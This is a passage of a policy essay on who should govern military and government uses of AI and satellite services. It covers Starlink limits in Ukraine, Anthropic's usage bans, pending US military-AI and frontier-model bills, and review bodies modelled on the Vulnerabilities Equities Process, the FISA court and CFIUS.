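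In October 2026 the restriction reportedly came from the US government. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones carrying Starshield terminals began losing their connections above about 160 kilometers per hour on October 14, and that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day. Three officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior official denied that the president had made the request, and Axios's sources denied that the administration was involved. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides any limits on it.

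Kherson is the clearest support for the accountability argument. If the Reuters account is right, one executive changed the course of a battle by withdrawing a service that soldiers were using. Crimea is harder to judge because Musk withheld a service he had never supplied there. But Ukraine could not get it from anyone else, so his decision still determined whether the attack could go ahead as planned.

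The October restriction shows that "elected officials" can mean the officials of two countries. Ukraine's government wanted its drones to fly, and American officials have a fair claim to decide how an ally uses a system that the United States controls. But nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the order, so this government control was hardly accountable. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a named person who can explain such a decision afterwards.

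The argument that companies should be free to refuse justifies SpaceX's decision on Crimea fairly well, since fear of complicity is the kind of reason it is meant to protect. But just as a surgeon may decline to operate but may not leave halfway through, that freedom doesn't extend to withdrawing service in Kherson, where soldiers were relying on SpaceX in combat.

The argument from technical knowledge supports neither of Musk's decisions. Starlink worked, and the disagreement was about how Russia would respond, a question on which a satellite company has no special expertise. Some American officials shared Musk's fear, so it may have been reasonable, but that did not give him the right to decide.

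A later arrangement between Ukraine and SpaceX makes better use of what each side knows. Since February 2, 2026, Ukraine has listed the terminals allowed to operate on its territory, and SpaceX has blocked the rest, to stop Russian forces from guiding drones with Starlink. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that a Russian agent still registered more than 1,000 terminals.

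Protection against abuse does not justify Musk's decisions either, because his refusals restrained Ukraine while it was resisting an invasion. One executive could do this only because SpaceX had no equal competitor, which is the danger critics of company power describe. In October 2026, a refusal by SpaceX might have protected Ukraine from the American order. There is no public sign that the company refused, and if Musk's description of Starshield is right, it may have had no chance to.

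### When a company's restriction blocks a good use

A company's right to refuse is easy to support when the forbidden use is mass surveillance, so a fairer test is a restriction that stops something most people would want. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) reports that, under Starlink's published terms, the service is not meant for "offensive or defensive weaponry." Ukraine's defensive weapons include interceptor drones, which shoot down the Russian Shahed drones that strike homes and power stations.

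If SpaceX enforced its terms by disconnecting every commercial terminal that moved faster than 160 kilometers per hour, an interceptor that relied on Starlink would lose its connection before it could catch a Shahed drone, which flies at roughly 180. Similarly, Ukrainian officials said that the October limits on Starshield slowed their interceptors, although the White House reportedly ordered those limits. Musk has said that Starlink's commercial service allows "civilian or defensive use," which is more than the written terms allow, but a speed limit would disconnect defensive drones as well as attacking ones.

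In this case, the argument from accountability clearly favors Ukraine's government. The argument from technical knowledge gives SpaceX little support. Khimich writes that Ukrainian forces had successfully guided drones with Starlink for years, so the statement in the terms that it is "not designed" for weapons is weak evidence that it would be unreliable. The argument about protection against abuse does not apply, because an interceptor over a Ukrainian city does not threaten anyone's liberty.

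The only argument left for SpaceX is its freedom to refuse, which still has some force. SpaceX published its terms, and in February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit military use of the service (Fortune, 2023). A company that never wanted to equip weapons may say so and stop allowing that use, but if it has tolerated the use for years, it should give Ukraine enough notice to find another connection. If no other connection exists, notice achieves little, and the case for requiring SpaceX to continue becomes strong.

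The same can happen with AI. A company that barred its model from all weapons would also bar it from an interceptor that has to choose a target within seconds. Anthropic's narrower ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably would not rule out using its model in an interceptor against Shahed drones, because they carry no crew.

Anyone who defends Anthropic's surveillance ban purely because companies should be free to restrict how their products are used must also defend SpaceX's restriction. Someone who defends the ban because mass surveillance is dangerous can consistently oppose SpaceX's restriction, but that defense depends on a judgment about which uses are harmful, and the company and the government may disagree about that.

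### How suppliers, legislatures and courts change the answer

| Argument | Several good suppliers | One supplier without an equal | Weak legislatures and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic accountability | A restriction leaves officials free to buy elsewhere | A restriction can decide whether an operation happens | Officials have a weaker claim to the last word |
| Freedom to refuse | Strong, but refusal may change little | Weaker, and a duty to continue service may be reasonable | Stronger, because the law may permit serious wrongs |
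| Technical knowledge | Customers can compare models | Customers depend more on the developer's account | A company's limit may be the only check |
| Protection against abuse | One refusal rarely stops the abuse | A refusal can stop it, but the company itself is more dangerous | The need for refusal is greatest |

Some conclusions hold no matter who has the last word. A company should state its limits before it sells, disclose known failures, and give warning before withdrawing a service that people's lives depend on. A government should avoid relying on a product it cannot replace.

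Competition makes it easier to find a supplier for any use, good or bad. If each of three suppliers had an independent 20 percent chance of refusing to support interceptors, all three would refuse less than 1 percent of the time. An agency looking for help with mass surveillance would benefit from the same choice of suppliers. Only a rule that binds every supplier can stop the surveillance while still allowing interceptors, which is why legislatures matter so much. Where a law addresses a use clearly and courts can enforce it, a company has much less reason to substitute its own judgment. Where lawmakers have left a gap, as with data that agencies buy about Americans, a company's refusal is easier to justify, but only as a temporary measure.

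The Starshield dispute gives mixed evidence on how well American institutions fill such gaps. Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The office declined and suggested that they ask the Air Force and Space Force, according to Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026). ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the office called the dispute a contractual matter. In November, two Democratic senators gave Musk until the end of the month to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026). They were still trying to find out who had ordered the restrictions.

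Informal pressure worked faster. By October 24, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said that both services were again running at the speeds Ukraine needed, and he thanked members of Congress and the press. One of his advisers, however, said a speed limit remained. This pressure was possible only because drone pilots noticed the restriction at once and their president could complain on their behalf. People would probably not notice if an agency gave their location records to an AI model.

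## Proposed ways to settle disputes: laws, regulators and review bodies

A law against a particular use of AI binds a government agency no matter which company supplies the AI, while a supplier's contract covers only that supplier's AI. Members of Congress proposed several such laws in 2026, but Congress had not enacted any by December 5. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Other bills would create a regulator for frontier models, but none appears to set up a body that could hear a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Three older American procedures, for software flaws, secret surveillance and foreign investment, are examples of how such a body might work and how it could fail.

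### Bills on military AI

Several bills would turn limits like Anthropic's into law. On March 11, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was writing one. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced another on March 17. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are too risky to leave to machines, however good AI becomes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand followed with her own bill in June. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the bill would prohibit the military's use of AI.

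| Bill | What it would do | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | Require a person to authorize lethal strikes by autonomous weapons; bar AI from spying on Americans and launching nuclear weapons | In committee |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | Ban offensive fully autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance, and AI in targeting or launching nuclear weapons | Introduced |
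| S. 4682 (Kelly, June) | Set requirements for human judgment in autonomous weapons | In committee |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed, June) | Set up reviews of military AI and ban three uses | Basis of the AI rules in the Senate's defense bill |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Banks and Gillibrand, October) | Make large AI contractors report security failures to the Pentagon | Introduced |

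The annual defense bill is the most likely route into law because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10 and approved it 18 to 9. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted AI rules based largely on the bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House version is weaker. *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the House draft for not strengthening human control of autonomous weapons. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The two chambers must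 agree on one text, so the final law could still omit the Senate's limits.

The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI while keeping it under human oversight. It would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to monitor people in the United States without a warrant, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment."

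That last phrase comes from the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which does not require anyone to approve each strike. The committee's draft makes it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against realistic opponents, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

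Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would review each autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Emil Michael, who pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on autonomous weapons, held that post during the dispute. The bill also exempts some weapons that nobody monitors continuously, if the defense secretary finds them safer than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. Letting committees block an exemption gives Congress a say in individual cases, but courts may strike down that power because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law.

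The surveillance ban has a larger gap. It covers monitoring, tracking and profiling "regardless of the origin of the data used," so an agency could not defend profiling residents from their location records by saying it had bought the records. But the same clause exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law." The agency's lawyers could argue that current law allows both the purchase and the analysis. If a court agreed, the ban would forbid little that is not already illegal. The Arms Control Association found the committee's version less specific on surveillance than the rival Democratic bills.

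None of the bills covered here would directly stop the Pentagon from punishing a supplier that insists on limits. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Senator Coons's office, presents the bill as a response to Pentagon attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies, but its three bans restrict only how the Pentagon uses AI. A supplier would benefit indirectly, because it would not have to negotiate contract limits that the law already set.

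The newest of the military bills would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers. It would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to report the theft of model weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would help with the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes to a model, but it would not give the companies any more information about how the Pentagon uses what it buys.

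### Three bills on frontier models

Congress has moved slowly on civilian AI too. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) highlights three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

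| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and stage | Rep. Lori Trahan; revised bill | Sen. Adam Schiff; bill | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government can block | Dangerous models | The release of any advanced model it has not approved | Dangerous releases, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
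| Federal safety standards | None that bind | A company needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards |

Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, had more Republican support. Two Republicans proposed it with Trahan's support, aiming to replace a patchwork of state laws with one national standard (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws.

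A fixed approval process would improve on the Commerce Department's letter of June 12, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of two models. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would at least know before a launch that it needed permission. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on hacking tasks in four to seven months, less than half that time, so an ability that only the leading companies have when the law passes could become public well before those measures apply.

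Unless the final law says otherwise, a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency decisions. Appeals would tend to favor release, because people who feared a model the regulator had allowed would find it harder to challenge that decision. They would need to show that it harmed them personally, and since Heckler v. Chaney (1985), courts have usually declined to review an agency's choice not to act.

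All three proposals regulate what companies build and release, but mostly not how customers use it. A regulator could find Claude safe enough to sell without deciding whether the Pentagon may use it to profile Americans or whether Anthropic may forbid that use. The regulator would also be part of a government that wants the best models for itself, and requiring approval would not by itself remove that conflict of interest.

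### How agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw

When a US agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker so the maker can repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017.

1. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it.
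2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to find a compromise.
4. If they cannot, a board of ten departments and agencies decides by majority vote. It normally meets every month.
5. An agency that loses can take the matter to the White House.
6. If the board withholds a flaw, it looks at the decision again every year.

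An ordinary contested case would therefore take about three to seven weeks. The board considers how many people use the software, how easily others might find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. Its members include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, which have reasons to want software repaired. No company or member of the public takes part.

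The record is hard to judge because little of it is public. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how serious the rest were. In a short report covering 2023, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which agencies had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many flaws it kept secret.

The most damaging known failure involved EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the attack in April. In May the WannaCry malware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, including those of about a third of England's hospital trusts. Agencies can also avoid the review process. In 2016 the FBI paid for a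 way into a dead gunman's iPhone without buying the technical details, then said it had no flaw to submit for review.

### A secret court with outside advocates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court dates from 1978. The chief justice selects its 11 members from sitting federal judges, who serve for up to seven years. To wiretap a suspected foreign agent in the United States, the government usually sends the court a draft application. Court lawyers question officials about it, and the government often revises it. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the surveillance first and apply within seven days. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government must apply again to continue the surveillance.

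For most of the court's history, judges heard only the government's side. Since 2015 the court has had a list of security-cleared outside advocates. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The government can appeal to a special three-judge court, but an advocate can only ask the judge to send a question there.

From 1979 through 2012 the court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. This count understates the judges' scrutiny, because the government withdraws or changes weak applications before a final ruling. The presiding judge counted three months of cases in 2013 and found that the court's questions had led to substantial changes in about 24 percent of them.

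Even so, the court's review has failed in at least two ways. From 2006 the court let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked an order in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court that heard both sides ruled that the statute had never authorized the program. Judges also depend on the government to be honest about facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all had apparent errors.

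Outside advocates have made some difference. In 2018, after hearing from them, a judge ruled that the FBI's rules for searching intelligence data for Americans' messages were unlawful. A special appeals court upheld a central part of that ruling in 2019, and the FBI had to start recording which searches concerned Americans.

### Negotiated security agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The Treasury Department chairs it, and eight other departments and offices, including the Pentagon, also vote. After a company files a full notice, the committee has up to 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. During this time it can negotiate a binding agreement, for example to keep sensitive data in the United States or let an outside monitor inspect the company.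 If the risk remains, the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Companies often withdraw and file again to get more time.

The committee received 233 full notices in 2023, investigated 128 and adopted security conditions in 35 cases. It can punish companies that break an agreement. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly.

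Negotiation does not always work. The committee began examining the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2019. In 2022 TikTok offered a draft agreement of about 90 pages, but officials did not believe anyone could reliably check compliance in such a large body of software. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale. Checking an AI model would be harder, because nobody can read it like ordinary code.

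The final decision is also political. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025. President Trump approved it in June after Nippon signed a security agreement that gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over some company decisions. Courts can do little about such a choice, but they can require a fair hearing. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and give it a chance to respond. Anthropic did not get this before its exclusion in 2026.

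### Anthropic's two bans under each procedure

None of these bodies could hear Anthropic's case today. Congress would have to extend their powers or create similar ones.

A board like the one for software flaws would have given other agencies a say before the Pentagon acted. The Commerce Department might have objected to damaging a leading American company, and the NSA, which later deployed Anthropic's Mythos model, might have objected to losing access to the company's products. The board could have decided which terms the government would accept. But Anthropic could not have brought the case or answered Michael's account of its behavior, and the decision would not have bound the company.

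A court with outside advocates is well suited to the dispute over Anthropic's surveillance ban. An agency would have to ask a judge for permission before profiling a city's residents. The judge would normally appoint an advocate to argue for the residents, who would not know about the case, because it raises a new legal question: whether the agency may use AI on location records it has bought. If the judge refused, the agency could not do the profiling with Claude, a rival's product or an open-weight model. Anthropic would have less reason to write its own ban.

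The same court would be poorly suited to rule on autonomous weapons, because judges have little experience with targeting and could not review individual strikes in time. They could decide in advance whether a type of weapon meets a legal standard, but only if Congress wrote a clearer standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment."

Negotiation suits the weapons dispute better, because Anthropic's main objection was that Claude was not reliable enough, and better test results could weaken that objection. If the two sides had filed their dispute on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, they would have kept the existing terms while Anthropic provided its evidence on Claude's errors and the Pentagon provided the error rates of human crews. An agreement might have allowed Claude in defensive weapons once an independent tester found that it made fewer mistakes than the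 crews. It might also have replaced phone calls to request exceptions with written rules, and required six months' notice before either side ended the contract.

Without an agreement, the president would have had to decide by June 9. This process would have been much slower than Hegseth's three-day deadline but faster than the courts, where Anthropic waited 200 days from filing its lawsuits to the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Its weakness is that President Trump, who ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, would have made the final decision. The Pentagon would also have voted on its own case unless Congress barred it.

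### A cryptographic weakness under each procedure

The process for software flaws comes closest to covering the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026, because an agency that learns of an unknown flaw may have to submit it. It is unclear whether that duty applies when a company volunteers the finding. The charter also gives the board options other than full disclosure or silence, such as advising organizations on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. The companies did something similar when they announced that weaknesses existed but withheld the methods.

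Microsoft could repair Windows with one update, but banks, hospitals and device makers may need years to replace an encryption method. An annual review would therefore be too slow for cryptography. A better rule would set a date for publishing the method of breaking the encryption and require a new vote to postpone publication. The NSA should not run the secretariat in such cases, because it has an interest in breaking foreign codes.

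A court could act within days, hear the company and the government, and appoint an advocate for the people who rely on the encryption. But an order against publication would face the same First Amendment barrier that protected the Pentagon Papers, so the government would probably win only a short delay in the publication of a working attack. The order would also not affect researchers abroad who found the same attack.

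Under a negotiated agreement, the company could promise to limit access to the method and publish it on an agreed date, and the government could promise to warn the organizations most at risk. This would have improved on the NSA's reported request for a pause. The agency disputes that report, and nobody has published the terms of the request. But the negotiators would need an interim agreement, because 105 days is a long time to leave a dangerous finding without rules.

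| | Board for software flaws | Court with outside advocates | Negotiated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could bring Anthropic's case | A government agency | The agency that wants the forbidden use | The Pentagon or Anthropic |
| Who could bring the cryptography case | An agency that learns of the weakness | The government, to delay publication | The company or an agency |
| Who decides | Ten agencies, then the White House | A judge, with limited appeals | Nine agencies, then the president |
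| How fast | About three to seven weeks | Days in an emergency, longer for a new legal question | Up to 105 days |
| What the public sees | A few yearly totals | Edited versions of important rulings | Yearly statistics, but rarely the agreement |
| Who speaks for the public | Civilian agencies | An advocate, in some cases | Only the agencies |
| Remedy for Anthropic's bans | A common government position that does not bind the company | A binding order on surveillance, little on weapons | Enforceable terms, with a monitor and penalties |
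| Remedy for the weakness | Full, partial or delayed disclosure by the government | A short delay, if the First Amendment allows it | A publication date and limits on access |

Of the three procedures, only the court's provides something like a lawyer for people outside the government and the company, and only when the judge appoints one. The other two would need a similar advocate to meet the basic requirement that everyone affected can be heard in some way. An advocate for residents or encryption users would need access to secret evidence and, unlike the court's current advocates, a right to appeal.

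### Replaceable models

Some disputes would matter less if the government could change suppliers easily. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes a design in which the model only produces analysis, while software owned by the state controls what happens next. In an intelligence system, it would work roughly like this:

1. The system records where each piece of data came from and how reliable it is.
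2. One or more models analyze the data and return their answers in a common format.
3. The state's software chooses which model to use and which answers need more checking.
4. A separate layer applies the military's own rules.
5. An authorized person decides whether to act.
6. The system logs the model version, the prompts and any human changes, so that investigators can trace a mistake and engineers can return to an earlier version.

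If a supplier withdrew, engineers would connect another model at the second step and leave the rest unchanged. The design also includes a reduced mode for when no suitable model is available. In the earlier bargaining example, if a common format cut the cost of switching from 15 to 3, the most an agency would give up to keep its supplier would fall from 25 to 13.

The proposal is conceptual and does not show that such a system works in the field. Two models can return answers in the same format but fail in different situations, so the military would still have to test the replacement. Having several suppliers under contract would help. Vincent reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. The Senate's defense bill would also have the Pentagon favor interoperable technology from several vendors, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA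 markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*.

Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that countries without a frontier company run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve and share resources with their neighbors, because few such countries could afford to train a frontier model themselves.

Making AI models easy to replace protects a government from its suppliers, but it does not protect the public from government misuse. An agency that can swap models within a day can also avoid every supplier that refuses to profile a million residents. This design is therefore safest where a law or court already limits how the agency can use AI.

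### Registers of decisions

A public register could establish what happened in a dispute, though it would not resolve it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies write a record before acting on any important decision, such as releasing a model or classing an incident as minor. The record would name who made the decision, who supplied the evidence and who objected beforehand, and it would show whether the company could still reverse the decision and what followed. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary without the objectors' names.

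Records made at the time might help settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's meeting with the Pentagon on December 4, 2025. The Pentagon later described Anthropic's offer as a demand for a role in military operations, but Judge Lin did not accept that description. A record from that week stating the exact offer and naming the executive who approved it would have left much less to dispute.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after somebody objected. This number is more useful than a count of stopped projects, because a company that listens early may rarely need to stop anything. But managers could easily inflate it by inventing weak objections and accepting them, so the supervisor would have to check a sample of full records.

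A company can start a register without waiting for a law or for its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues see it as a first step toward contracts, and later laws, that give an outsider the power to stop a dangerous project. But a company can record only what it knows. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, so agencies would need registers of their own. Both defense bills move slightly in this direction, though neither would create a public register. The Senate committee's text would create a store of data on failures and near misses in military AI, and the House Armed Services Committee drafted a Pentagon program to report and track AI incidents.

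### Delay, capture, secrecy and the advantage of large companies

Military officers and software defenders often cannot wait weeks for a ruling. Review bodies can avoid much of this delay by ruling on types of use in advance, as the court could for surveillance programs. For urgent cases, Congress could allow an emergency order that expires unless a judge extends it. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from June 12 to June 30. Under a 14-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to justify it to a judge by June 26.

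A lack of staff can delay reviews even when the law sets deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a required review works only if the government's AI testing center has enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Otherwise, officials must either hold back safe models or approve dangerous ones without a proper check.

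The same institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing because there are only about five frontier companies. Private assessors would have very few possible clients and might hesitate to offend one. Government testers, however, may face pressure from superiors who want the model for the military or are angry with its maker. A tester should therefore work for an agency that does not buy the model, serve a fixed term and publish any disagreement with the final decision. These rules would make capture harder, but a president could still replace the agency's leaders.

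Secrecy is sometimes necessary. For example, nobody should publish a working attack on a bank's encryption. The surveillance court's history suggests that facts can be kept secret but interpretations of the law should not be. Its approval of the phone records program lasted for years partly because outsiders could not see how the government and the judges had interpreted the statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting officials classify a record's contents but never its existence, which is a useful minimum. Even this minimum would have let Australians know in August that OpenAI had an incident under review, though not that it involved Medicare.

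Regulation can also strengthen the companies it is meant to control. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion, but 40 percent for one that earned $50 million. Thresholds reduce this problem. The original FRONTIER Act set requirements by the size of the developer, and the Banks-Gillibrand bill would exempt contractors with less than $100 million in Pentagon AI work.

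Thresholds help less with open-weight models. A company that publishes its weights cannot promise a regulator that it will watch for misuse or repair safeguards after release, so an approval system would probably favor closed models, even when the developers are the same size. Favoring closed models may be justified when a model can break into well-defended networks. For less dangerous models, it would make customers, including governments, more dependent on the few companies whose power the law is meant to limit.
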